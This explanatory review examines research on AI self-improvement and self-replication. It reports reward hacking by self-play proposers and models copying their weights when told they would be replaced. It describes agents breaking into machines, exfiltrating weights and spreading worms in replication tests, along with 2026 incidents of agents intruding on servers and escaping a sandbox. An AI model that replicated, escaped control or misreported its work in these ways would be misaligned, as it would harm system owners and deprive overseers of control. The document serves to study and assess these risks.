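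Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) report a much longer run in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They gave a 7-billion-weight prover 3,323 formal problems and trained it for about 200 rounds. For each unsolved problem, the model proposes an easier one that might lead towards it. A frozen copy of the model, the Guide, scores the proposal for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score, so a hard but irrelevant problem earns little.

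To estimate where the run would end, they fitted a curve to the share of problems solved:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

C is the number of outputs the model has generated, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the value of C at which the model has covered half the distance from R₀ to A, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. The estimated ceiling was 67.1 percent, about 7 percent higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the formula assumes a ceiling, the fit can estimate where progress would level off but can't show that it must.

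The gain on the hardest problems is more informative. The new method solved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. The small model also overtook a related model with 671 billion weights, but that comparison favors the small model because it had made 1,600 attempts at each problem by round 200, and the larger model had made four.

### How the loop fails

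Bailey and colleagues also tested the system without the Guide. The proposer began to write statements with conclusions of the form "this, or this, or this". More than 80 percent of its problems eventually had that form, compared with less than 10 percent of the originals, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Lean accepted the proofs and the problems had the right difficulty, but they didn't help with anything else. This is the same fault as in the programs that fooled their scoring code, except that here the system exploits the rule for choosing tasks. A growing number of solved exercises without matching progress on problems from outside the loop is a sign of this fault. The damage here was modest, since the estimated ceiling fell only to 65.5 percent. When the researchers also stopped showing the proposer the unsolved problems, the whole advantage over ordinary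 reinforcement learning disappeared.

Freezing the proposer prevents it from learning such tricks, but the solver then soon masters everything the proposer tends to ask.

Variety can shrink in the tasks or in the answers. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tended to concentrate on certain topics even when its starting theorems were diverse. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) helps explain why this matters. It treats theorems as points in a network and links two of them if every prover of a given kind has nearly the same chance of proving either. A proposer moves through this network in small steps, and one of the paper's results assumes that these steps connect the network well enough. A proposer that stays in one region never reaches the theorems in the others, no matter how reliable the verifier is.

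The solver's answers become less varied when it settles on one approach to each problem. It then either always solves a given problem or always fails, and the proposer's reward is zero in both cases. Bailey and colleagues found that one popular training method stopped the proposer from learning in this way. An outsider can miss the problem because the solver's first-try answers may still be improving. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a study in which models gave more correct answers on the first try, but their answers became less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

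Outside mathematics and programming, there is usually no verifier as reliable as Lean or Python, because no program can run an essay or a business plan to check whether it is right. One substitute is to let the model answer many times and reward the most common answer. If the model answers 17 in 60 percent of its attempts and the correct 19 in the rest, training makes the wrong answer more common. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which this method helped at first, but long training ended in a sudden collapse. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites a case in which models learned to ignore the question and give one fixed answer. Because such a model's answers always match, its own measure of success rises while its score on an outside test falls.

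Another substitute is a language model as judge, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that the judge's competence limits what it can reward. Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful, because people learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their answers imperfectly, and because automatic checkers for ordinary mathematical prose have improved quickly. An imperfect check may be good enough for a while, though how long probably depends on how quickly the model finds the errors that the check lets through.

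### Training on a model's own output

In the last failure, rare things disappear because each new model trains on text from the previous one. This can happen without any exploit or wrong answer. For example, if one sentence in a thousand contains a rare word, and each new model trains on 1,000 sentences generated by its predecessor, the chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, even if every model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training text. Once the word is missing from a model's training text, that model can't generate it for the next one, so the loss is permanent. The probability that the word has disappeared after five generations is about 73 percent.

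Researchers call this model collapse. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the evidence that successive generations lose variety, that larger models are affected too, and that even a small share of machine-written text can be harmful. Uncommon outputs, such as unusual phrasings or minority answers, are affected first, so an average score may hardly change at the start.

Fresh data is the obvious remedy. If the original 1,000 sentences stay in every training set, the rare word never disappears. In mathematics and programming, the model can produce fresh data itself, because running each new task through Python or Lean adds information the model didn't have about whether its answer was right. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites a similar finding about self-play. The loop survives if something controls which data enter the training set and the reward depends on something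 real. If either is missing, the loop normally collapses.

The training data have to be new as well as verified, because Lean accepts a correct proof even if it is the thousandth of its kind. *R-Diverse* supports this, since a version of the loop designed to keep the tasks varied improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6 on the test where R-Zero collapsed. Collapse looks avoidable with varied tasks and a good verifier, but five rounds are too few to show that improvement continues indefinitely.

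### What self-set tasks add

Setting its own training tasks does not help a model replicate. Absolute Zero changes a model's weights on the researchers' computers, but the model does not find another machine or start a copy there. Self-written training data could matter for replication if a model used it to train a new model, as Hintze has tried with small models. But that is a way of rebuilding a model, and it needs separate evidence.

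Systems that set their own training tasks do contribute to self-improvement where a verifier exists. The process is even slightly recursive, because a proposer that learns gives the solver better exercises than a frozen one, and a better solver makes harder exercises useful. But people wrote the update procedure, which stays the same throughout. People also did some of the judging that the loop appears to do alone. Before the main experiment, Bailey and colleagues read the problems from a long trial run, noted what was wrong with them, and changed the Guide's instructions until it gave such problems lower scores.

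## Can a language model rebuild itself from a program it writes?

A model could reproduce by writing out its own weights. *Neural Network Quine* (2018) describes a small network trained to do this, but when the network also had another task, getting better at copying itself made it worse at that task. In Hintze's *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a preprint from November 2026, the model instead outputs a short program that trains a new model, which outputs the same program. This is the most direct test so far of whether writing code can amount to reproduction.

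### The cycle

Hintze calls the program a genome. His experiments run in a sandbox, "the box", where programs have no network connection and can't touch files outside their own folder. Each generation has four steps:

1. The box runs the genome, which writes a second program, the trainer.
2. The box runs the trainer and hands it the text of the genome. The trainer builds a small network with random weights and trains it to predict each character of that text from the ones before.
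3. The box gives the trained model the prompt "Let there be life!" and generates text from it, drawing each character at random according to the model's probabilities.
4. This text is the offspring's genome, and the box runs it in turn.

The genome has both uses described in von Neumann's scheme. The box runs it as instructions, and the model memorises it as text. The child inherits only the text, so its weights start at random and must be trained again in every generation.

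The simplest genome is 1,791 characters of Python and trains a model with about a million weights. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 out of 20 offspring were exact copies. The copies made further copies, as self-replication requires. To copy the whole text correctly 70 percent of the time, a model can make only about one mistake in 5,000 characters.

But these models have learned nothing except their genome. They reproduce the program from memory, and none of them could write a different one.

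### Which models can write a genome

Hintze gave ordinary language models the much harder task of writing such a program. His prompt described the box and its rules, including a ban on writing the genome directly into the new model's weights. The larger models had one conversation each, with up to five attempts and an error report after every failure. A genome counted as a success if it produced a working grandchild.

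Five flagship models succeeded: GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Laguna S 2.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3.5 Super. Two open-weight models of about 30 billion weights, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, also succeeded. None of the smaller models that Hintze ran on local hardware succeeded, although those with up to 8 billion weights had ten conversations each. He ran them in a compressed form, which may have weakened them. Some other frontier models also failed, but a single conversation is weak evidence that a model can't do something.

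GPT-6.1 Sol's program prevents nearly all copying errors by multiplying the new model's scores by 16 before the box draws a character. If the right character was 40 times as likely as a wrong one, it becomes 40¹⁶ times as likely.

None of these seven models reproduced itself. The replicator is the tiny model that GPT-6.1 Sol's program builds, which outputs one Python file. GPT-6.1 Sol itself stays on OpenAI's servers, as a chatbot does when it writes a computer worm.

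### Selection for better copying

Hintze built a replicator that copied itself poorly to test whether selection could improve it. Its genome ends with 48 comment lines that hold simple arithmetic steps, such as "subtract 10 from r". The results set the size of the network, the length of its training and the learning rate (how strongly each training step changes the weights). Python ignores comments, so a copying error in these lines can alter the next model without crashing the program. Only about 5.5 percent of this replicator's offspring were exact copies.

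Each generation had 100 places, and every model received the same computing budget B. Training the model cost C and each offspring cost R, so a working model produced

k = ⌊(B − C)/R⌋

offspring, where the brackets mean rounding down. With B = 40, C = 15.6 and R = 1, all in trillions of operations, the original had 24 offspring, of which one or two were exact copies. The box then drew 100 offspring at random for the next generation. It gave no other score, so a lineage could spread only by leaving offspring that worked.

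Copy accuracy rose from 5.5 to 92 percent over 16 generations. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce, and the population nearly died out. Two copying errors account for the recovery. Each deleted a line break, which fused two comment lines into one that the program couldn't read. One error made the network slightly wider, and the other raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00025. An engineer could have made both changes in a minute, and all 88 working models in the last generation had inherited them.

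An earlier version rewarded training with little compute instead of producing offspring that worked. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out a generation later.

Hintze also tested whether a lineage could acquire a skill. One genome carried a table of 64 letters that steered a simulated agent, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The trainer deliberately varied only these letters. After 107 steps and 1.25 hours on one graphics processor, the lineage had a perfect table. But an ordinary program that mutated the same table without a language model improved just as quickly, so the language model copied the genome but didn't speed up the search. Parts of a genome that weren't under selection also decayed. A lineage that carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France,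 could answer questions about only 84 of them after 300 steps.

### Why exact copying prevents evolution

Retraining is an indirect way to reproduce, since software can simply copy the weight file, as the agents in Pan and colleagues' study did. But exact copies have no variation for selection to act on, so their lineage can't evolve.

Hintze therefore built a replicator that copies its model's 10,761 weights with occasional random changes. At the highest of four mutation rates, each weight had a one in 10,000 chance of changing, or about one change per child. He ran 100 populations at each rate for up to 5,000 generations, selecting for the ability to catch blocks.

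The average accuracy of the working models rose from 50 percent to between 57 and 60 percent and then stalled. The best population reached 77 percent. At the highest rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out, because damage accumulated faster than selection removed it. Code made up 1,430 of the 2,030 characters each model had to produce, so most changes with any visible effect broke the replicator before they could improve its play.

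Another 12 populations at that rate stopped mutating. In each, the models had begun to write a `#` in the middle of the line that alters the weights. Python treats the rest of a line after `#` as a comment, so the program still copied the weights but no longer changed them.

Exact copiers take over because more of their offspring work. Suppose a tenth of a mutating model's offspring don't work, while all of an exact copier's do. If the two kinds start out equally common, after 20 generations there will be only 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, as many mutating models as exact copiers. Accurate copying takes living things substantial resources, but a computer can copy a file perfectly with almost none. When Hintze tried to prevent this outcome by not letting exact copies reproduce, all 80 further populations died out.

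This limit applies to a lineage that changes blindly and without outside help. AI systems as a group can still evolve through people's choices. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that AI systems differ in their algorithms and data, and developers adapt new systems from old ones. Cheaper or more accurate systems can then replace the others, even if no system copies itself.

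A model can also edit its own weights and test the results. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its weights and a way to test its edits. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised the model's accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. But the model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions, and three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so gains did not accumulate from one session to the next, which a lineage would require.

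### Teaching a real model

A useful language model can't fit everything it has learned into its genome, as the models in these experiments could. Alibaba trained even its small Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, on about 36 trillion tokens. The model has no copy of that text, so its child has to learn from what the parent generates.

For this test the genome grew to 14,258 characters. It writes one program that makes the parent generate text and another that trains a new network from random weights. The child learns to match the probabilities the parent assigns to every possible next token, which provide more information than the chosen token alone. At regular intervals, the child is also trained on the genome. Qwen3-0.6B was too small to write such a program itself, so Hintze first trained it to recite one.

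After two billion tokens, the child copied the genome almost perfectly. Of 16 genomes it generated, 13 would write the right programs, and 11 of those were exact copies. It had learned much less of everything else. Hintze measured this on seven standard benchmarks as

recovery = (child's accuracy − chance) / (parent's accuracy − chance)

If guessing scores 25 percent on a four-choice test and the parent scores 75 percent, a child that scores 43 percent has recovered 36 percent of the parent's margin over guessing. Average recovery was also 36 percent. The child answered 28 of 100 factual questions correctly, compared with 79 for the parent, and wrote none of the harder Python functions correctly. Still, that is a lot to recover for a child trained on one token for every 18,000 in its parent's original training.

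The child lost fewer of the facts its parent was most confident about, and imitated its parent less well on text unlike the parent's own output. Hintze expects each generation to lose more, as usually happens when models train on other models' output. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, found that verified real data can counteract such losses, but Hintze's lineage receives none. Gilestro also found that the number of real examples matters, rather than their share of the training set.

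Hintze produced a grandchild model, but none of its offspring worked. It was trained from a genome generated by a child that had itself been trained on 800 million tokens. That genome set the grandchild's training at only 100 million tokens, and a direct child of the original also failed with so little, so a longer run might succeed. Nobody has yet shown that a real language model can keep this cycle going.

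### What a better copy would cost

The child of two billion tokens took about two days on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor that costs $100 to $200 to rent for that long, or three days on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that a child of 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days and have about two thirds of its parent's knowledge. A population of 100 such children would take one consumer card about four and a half years, and he concludes that evolving such a population is infeasible for now.

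That conclusion depends on the hardware. At the same rental price, 100 H200s could train the whole generation in ten days for $50,000 to $100,000. A company could afford this but would have little reason to do it, since it could make an exact copy of the parent by copying a file of about 1.2 gigabytes.

The estimate of quality is less certain than the estimate of time. Hintze trained children on up to two billion tokens and extrapolated his curves to 100 billion. His best curve for the benchmarks levels off at a recovery of 0.41, give or take 0.09, but a straight line fits the data as well, so the gap might keep closing. The "two thirds" also fits factual recall better than skill. At 10 billion tokens, the same curves predict 57 correct answers to factual questions, compared with the parent's 79. They predict a benchmark recovery of only about 0.4, though values up to 0.65 are plausible.

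| Mode | What the child inherits | What varies | Cost of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the file | All the weights | Nothing | Storage and a file transfer |
| Retrain from a program | The text of the program | Characters, through copying errors or deliberate variation | About 16 trillion operations for a model of 27,000 weights |
| Mutate the weights | The weights, with a few random changes | The weights | Almost nothing, but many copies fail |
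| Teach a child | The program and part of the parent's knowledge | The program, and what the child fails to learn | Two days on an H200 for a weak copy of a 0.6-billion-weight model |
| Copy and fine-tune | The weights and a collection of training text | The training text, and through it the weights | A file transfer and a short training run |

Hintze proposes the last mode as a solution but did not test it. Each model would copy its weights exactly, then train the copy a little further on text that it inherits and may alter. The copy would start with all of its parent's knowledge and change through training instead of random damage. SEAL already writes text for its own training, but Hintze knows of no system that passes such text down a lineage and selects among the results. For a large model, this looks like the most practical mode that allows evolution.

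### How much weight the study can bear

The preprint has one author and has not yet been peer reviewed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the genomes and code, run the experiments and analyse the results, which Hintze says he reviewed. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a critique. The central claim should be easy to check, because the preprint prints the genomes in full and the simplest one limits its training to 15 minutes. The results on Qwen3-0.6B are harder to repeat and come from a single training run. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, addresses the related problem of keeping populations of AI systems safe when they reproduce and undergo selection.

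A sceptic could object that the box contributes too much, since it runs the programs, supplies the training software and draws the text from each model. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) made a similar objection to networks that output their own weights, because the machinery for copying and training them lies outside the network. Hintze answers that viruses depend on a host cell in the same way. His answer is reasonable, because the box treats every genome alike and would produce no child if a genome were replaced with an inert file. But the result doesn't show that a model could find a machine that would run its output.

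The first genome also needed a designer. *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Richards, 2026) showed that replicators can arise without a designer from random 32-byte programs that interact in pairs and mutate. Those programs only had to copy a few bytes of memory, but a program that trains a language model is far less likely to appear by chance.

Hintze warns that someone could already evolve a tiny replicator to exploit a security weakness instead of catching blocks. That is plausible, but his comparison suggests that an attacker could evolve the exploit as quickly without a language model. No model has yet written a program that rebuilds the model itself, and size is one obstacle. The smallest model that wrote a working genome has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B, and even Qwen3-0.6B passed on only a third of its margin.

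## Can a model copy itself to other machines and keep spreading?

Hintze's retrained child of Qwen3-0.6B lost most of its parent's skill. By contrast, copying a weight file preserves all of the model's skill and takes minutes instead of days. The remaining obstacles are practical, and since 2024 researchers have tested how well models overcome them. Success rates range from 0 to 90 percent, and much of the variation comes from how many steps the researchers had already completed for the agent.

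### The four parts of the task

Researchers call the full ability autonomous replication and adaptation. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from April 2025, divides replication into four parts:

1. Obtaining resources: the agent gets the money or computing power to run a copy, for example by opening an account with a cloud company.
2. Obtaining the weights: it gets its own weight file out of the place where its developer keeps it.
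3. Running the copy: it installs the weights and harness on a new machine and starts them.
4. Persisting: it keeps its access to the machine and stays out of human control for a long time.

Getting a copy of the weights is easy for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the file. It may be the hardest part for a closed model, because the weights stay on the developer's servers and an agent that rents the model never has access to them. An agent that breaks into machines doesn't need money to get computers to run on.

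An agent has to succeed at every part, so even moderate failure rates compound. If it manages each of the four parts 80 percent of the time, and the results are independent, it completes the whole task in about 41 percent of its attempts (0.8⁴). At 50 percent each, it succeeds in only 6 percent. The institute tests the parts separately and concludes only that a model that fails some of them probably can't replicate on its own. A model may still fail to combine the parts even if it passes every test.

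### Tests that gave the agent access

In their first study, from December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan gave each agent the files, the machine and the instruction to replicate. The agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a running copy in five of ten trials, and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in nine of ten. The copy ran on the same machine as the original, so the study tested only the third part of the task. With only ten trials per agent, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at about 24 to 76 percent for the first agent and 60 to 98 percent for the second, so the study doesn't firmly establish which was better. A forum post, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, criticizes the statistics on similar grounds.

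In the Fudan group's second study, in March 2025, 11 of 32 systems replicated without human help. The smallest of the 11 had 14 billion weights, about 28 gigabytes at two bytes each, so replication no longer required a large model. But the agents again had access to the machine where the copy would run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 70 percent success rate for Qwen2.5-32B with that access.

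*RepliBench* covers more of the self-replication process. It has 20 task families, with 65 individual tasks according to the text of the institute's announcement and 86 according to a caption. The institute tested seven models and showed results for the best five. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when only the hardest versions counted.

A task counts as solved in these scores if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds in 6.7 percent of single attempts scores about 50 percent, because 1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. This measure is fair for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but it overstates the agent's chances of success if the first failure raises an alarm.

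The models did well where a service had a clear interface, such as renting a server or sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the simulated identity check required to open an ordinary bank account, although the UK AI Security Institute expected better image generators to change that. They also struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would keep running. Some scores may be too low, because a few models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, or refused once they noticed that the environment was simulated.

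The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The rise is good evidence that models improved, but the tasks are simplified versions of replication, so 60 percent is not the chance that a model would succeed on the open internet.

### Breaking in and copying the weights

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published the first test, as far as they know, in which a model had to break into a machine before copying itself there. They gave the agent one prompt, instructing it to gain control of a second computer and set up a working copy on it. The agent had to find a security flaw in a web application, use it to get a login, transfer the weights and harness, and start a model server. A run counted as a success if the new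 copy answered a request.

Each target had a single common, easily exploited flaw and no added defenses. The researchers also tested closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Because the closed models couldn't copy themselves, they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion weights, whose files the researchers had placed on the starting machine.

| Model | What it copied | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
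|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19 percent) | 9 of 124 (7 percent) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13 percent) | 4 of 31 (13 percent) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33 percent) | 16 of 59 (27 percent) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6 percent) | 2 of 36 (6 percent) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16 percent) | 6 of 43 (14 percent) |
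| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81 percent) | 29 of 40 (73 percent) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33 percent) | 12 of 82 (15 percent) |

The highest figure, 81 percent, is therefore not a rate of self-replication. Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model rather than a copy of itself, just as the chatbot that writes a computer worm doesn't copy itself. The score still matters because the installed Qwen model may be able to replicate, and because the scores of Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 percent between the releases of May 2025 and February 2026. Air and colleagues expect open-weight models to follow.

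Many runs failed after the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 percent of the runs that it didn't refuse, but only 26 percent got as far as finding the model files, a task it had to hand to a second agent. The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B had a better result, but the difference is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap and the two models used different harnesses.

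A copy that answers one request may be unable to copy itself. To test this, the researchers saved the state of successful copies and started each one against a new target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 percent of runs at the second machine and 6 percent at the third. With one attempt at each of the three machines, the chance of completing the chain would be 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one in a thousand, though an agent that can retry would do better.

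In the most impressive trial, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada, then left it alone. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next copy spread to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working.

This meets the conditions for self-replication. The model transferred its own weights and harness, its child and grandchild each made another copy, and an inert file in its place would have produced nothing. But the researchers supplied much of what the model needed. Every machine in the chain had a suitable data-centre processor, every target had a flaw that was easy to exploit, and a fixed name on each machine led to the next target. The trial was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers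 at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and two other institutions built a comparable prototype, which runs its model on the machines it breaks into and uses that model to work out how to infect more.

### Spreading without a data centre

Few computers have the processors that Palisade's agents needed, so Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested cheap household devices. Both work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, was published on 12 October and reports separate experiments that are easy to mistake for one.

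In one experiment, researchers split Google's Gemma 4, which has 26 billion weights, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory for it. Together, the boxes ran the model at 0.39 tokens per second, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). At that speed, a 400-token reply takes about 17 minutes, and an agent that needs 10,000 tokens to plan and carry out one copy would take about seven hours to generate them. The researchers split the model themselves, so the experiment shows that such hardware can run a useful model, but not that the model can spread to it on its own.

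Another experiment tested whether small models could set up a model on unfamiliar hardware. One with 9 billion weights succeeded on eight of nine types of device. Small models also did better with notes written by their predecessors. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the first generation completed the setup task in 45 percent of attempts and later generations in up to 84 percent. Successive generations can therefore adapt through these notes while their weights stay the same.

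The third experiment tested whether a worm could spread. Zhou and Freeman placed it on one of eight simulated Android devices and told it to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model to do so. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

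*Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) found a similar weakness in a small model that controlled a remote-access program on ordinary hardware. The model completed 10.9 percent of its intrusion tasks. It succeeded when it could infer the right action from what it saw in one step, and failed whenever it had to recover from an error. The surrounding software worked, so such a system might need only a better model, but the experiment tested only short tasks on one target.

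Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, rejected Anthropic's conclusion. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target devices required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds the objection that the controlling model ran elsewhere. If so, GLM-5.2 spread a worm that set up other copies of a model, but its own weights stayed where they were.

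Zhou and Freeman accept part of this criticism. They call the result an upper bound on real-world success because breaking in was trivial. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes them as saying "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The experiment still gives useful evidence about the steps after a break-in. Poorly protected devices are also common. Kimwolf, a botnet that involved no AI model, infected and took control of more than two million of them, mostly Android TV boxes.

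Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after". The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported this as a prediction that small models would replicate autonomously by the end of the year, which is a stronger claim. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have reported that the forecast had come true, and La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger as theoretical. If a small model completed the eight-device test now, that would confirm the forecast about ability, but it would not show that AI models are spreading through people's televisions.

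### What a success rate leaves out

These tests differ mainly in whether anyone told the model to replicate, whether the researchers had removed the defences, whether the model copied itself or another model, and whether the copy made a further copy.

| Test | Told to replicate? | Defences | What was the copy? | Did the copy copy again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, December 2024 | Yes | None, on a single machine | The same model and harness | Success didn't require it |
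| UK AI Security Institute, *RepliBench* | Yes, through assigned tasks | Simulated, of varying strength | A model the testers supplied | One family of tasks tested this, and models struggled |
| Air and colleagues, open-weight models | Yes | One easy flaw and no other defence | The same model and harness | Yes, up to the third machine |
| Air and colleagues, closed models | Yes | One easy flaw and no other defence | Qwen3.5-122B | The rates cover only the first copy |
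| Zhou and Freeman, eight devices | Yes | No login | A worm and a working model, controlled from elsewhere according to critics | The worm spread, but critics dispute what did the copying |

The tests in the table differed, so it is wrong to average their rates or draw a trend through them. Qwen3.6-27B had to break into another machine before copying itself, so its rate of 33 percent, compared with 90 percent in the first Fudan study, doesn't mean that models got worse.

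Refusals can change a success rate as much as the defences do. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, so its success rate is 33 percent if refusals are excluded and 15 percent if they count as failures. The higher figure is the better measure of ability, because an attacker could reword a prompt after a refusal, and the refusals varied with how the researchers presented the task.

### Ability and inclination

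None of these tests shows that a model would try to replicate without being asked. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study that bears on that question. In it, Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind the Darwin Gödel Machine) gave agents control of a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software that starts, stops and duplicates programs, and then put the agents under operational pressure. The researchers didn't ask the agents to replicate, but more than half of the models attempted to.

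However, starting more copies of a program is also the normal way to handle a heavy load on such a cluster, so an agent may do it for the same reason a human administrator would. The copies would be better evidence of an inclination to spread if the agent made more than its task required, exceeded a stated limit or kept them running after the load had dropped.

In a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues, some models that were told they were about to be replaced occasionally tried to copy their weights to another server. Copying would have helped the model keep running, so a harmless explanation is harder to find here. But the researchers had set up a situation in which copying was an obvious move, and the study didn't measure how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

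The UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate, in an assessment of models released up to October 2025. Its announcement of *RepliBench* suggested that the main barriers may be a lack of ability rather than motivation, because models had tried to escape human control in experiments. Both can be true, since researchers can provoke the behaviour but nobody had yet seen it arise without provocation. If ability was the main barrier, the absence of spontaneous attempts is less reassuring now than it was in 2025, because models have become more capable since then.

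A replicator can also be dangerous without any inclination of its own to spread, because someone can tell it to, as every researcher in the table did, and can choose an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert, Watkins, who considers attackers using AI a more immediate worry than AI systems roaming the internet by themselves.

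### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack the company and the incident was not a replication test. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that an internal research prototype called IM1 carried out most of the activity, with some participation by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran code on dozens of servers and gained full control of one. Some of them reproduced an exploit and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

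At Anthropic, a Mythos model escaped from a sandbox by finding and exploiting real security flaws. In a separate experiment, Anthropic asked three instances of one Claude model to move the same software to three different programming languages. The instances deployed self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Because their goals conflicted, the result is relevant to what models are inclined to do, but releasing malware doesn't mean that a model has copied itself.

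These accounts do not show that any model copied its own weights. Air and colleagues state that the Mythos escape involved no transfer of weights. The accounts of the OpenAI incident and the Claude experiment don't mention weights, so it is unconfirmed whether either model copied its own.

After the OpenAI incident, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. The abilities the agents showed in the incident make the concern reasonable, but the agents didn't build such a botnet, and the time span is his own estimate. In November, several American companies and the Federal Aviation Administration had computer failures, and the Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's belief that superintelligence could be responsible. Investigators attributed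 the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a problem with network capacity.

### When a population of copies grows

One successful copy doesn't lead to a growing population if people remove copies faster than new ones appear. Let b be the number of new copies that each copy makes per day, and d the rate at which people remove copies. If there are N₀ copies at the start, and both rates stay constant, the expected number after t days is

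N(t) = N₀e^((b − d)t)

The population doubles every 0.69/(b − d) days if b is larger than d, and shrinks if b is smaller.

Zhou and Freeman expect "a doubling time of days" for a replicator on household devices. Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days when nobody removes any. Then b is 0.69/3, or about 0.23 per day.

Data from an earlier botnet, Mirai, provide realistic values for d. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92 percent of the infections disappeared within 14 days, compared with 74 percent when nobody notified the customers. If the infections disappeared at a constant rate, d was about 0.18 per day for quarantined customers and 0.096 for those who weren't notified. The table applies these rates to a population that starts with 100 copies.

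| Doubling time without removal | Copies after 30 days, no removal | Removal at the slower Mirai rate | Removal with quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 102,400 | 5,700 | 460 |
| 5 days | 6,400 | 360 | 29 |
| 8 days | 1,350 | 75 | 6 |

Quarantine shrinks the population only if its doubling time would otherwise be longer than about 3.8 days, or about 7.2 days at the slower rate. "A doubling time of days" could be above or below either limit, so we can't tell from the phrase alone whether ordinary defences would be enough.

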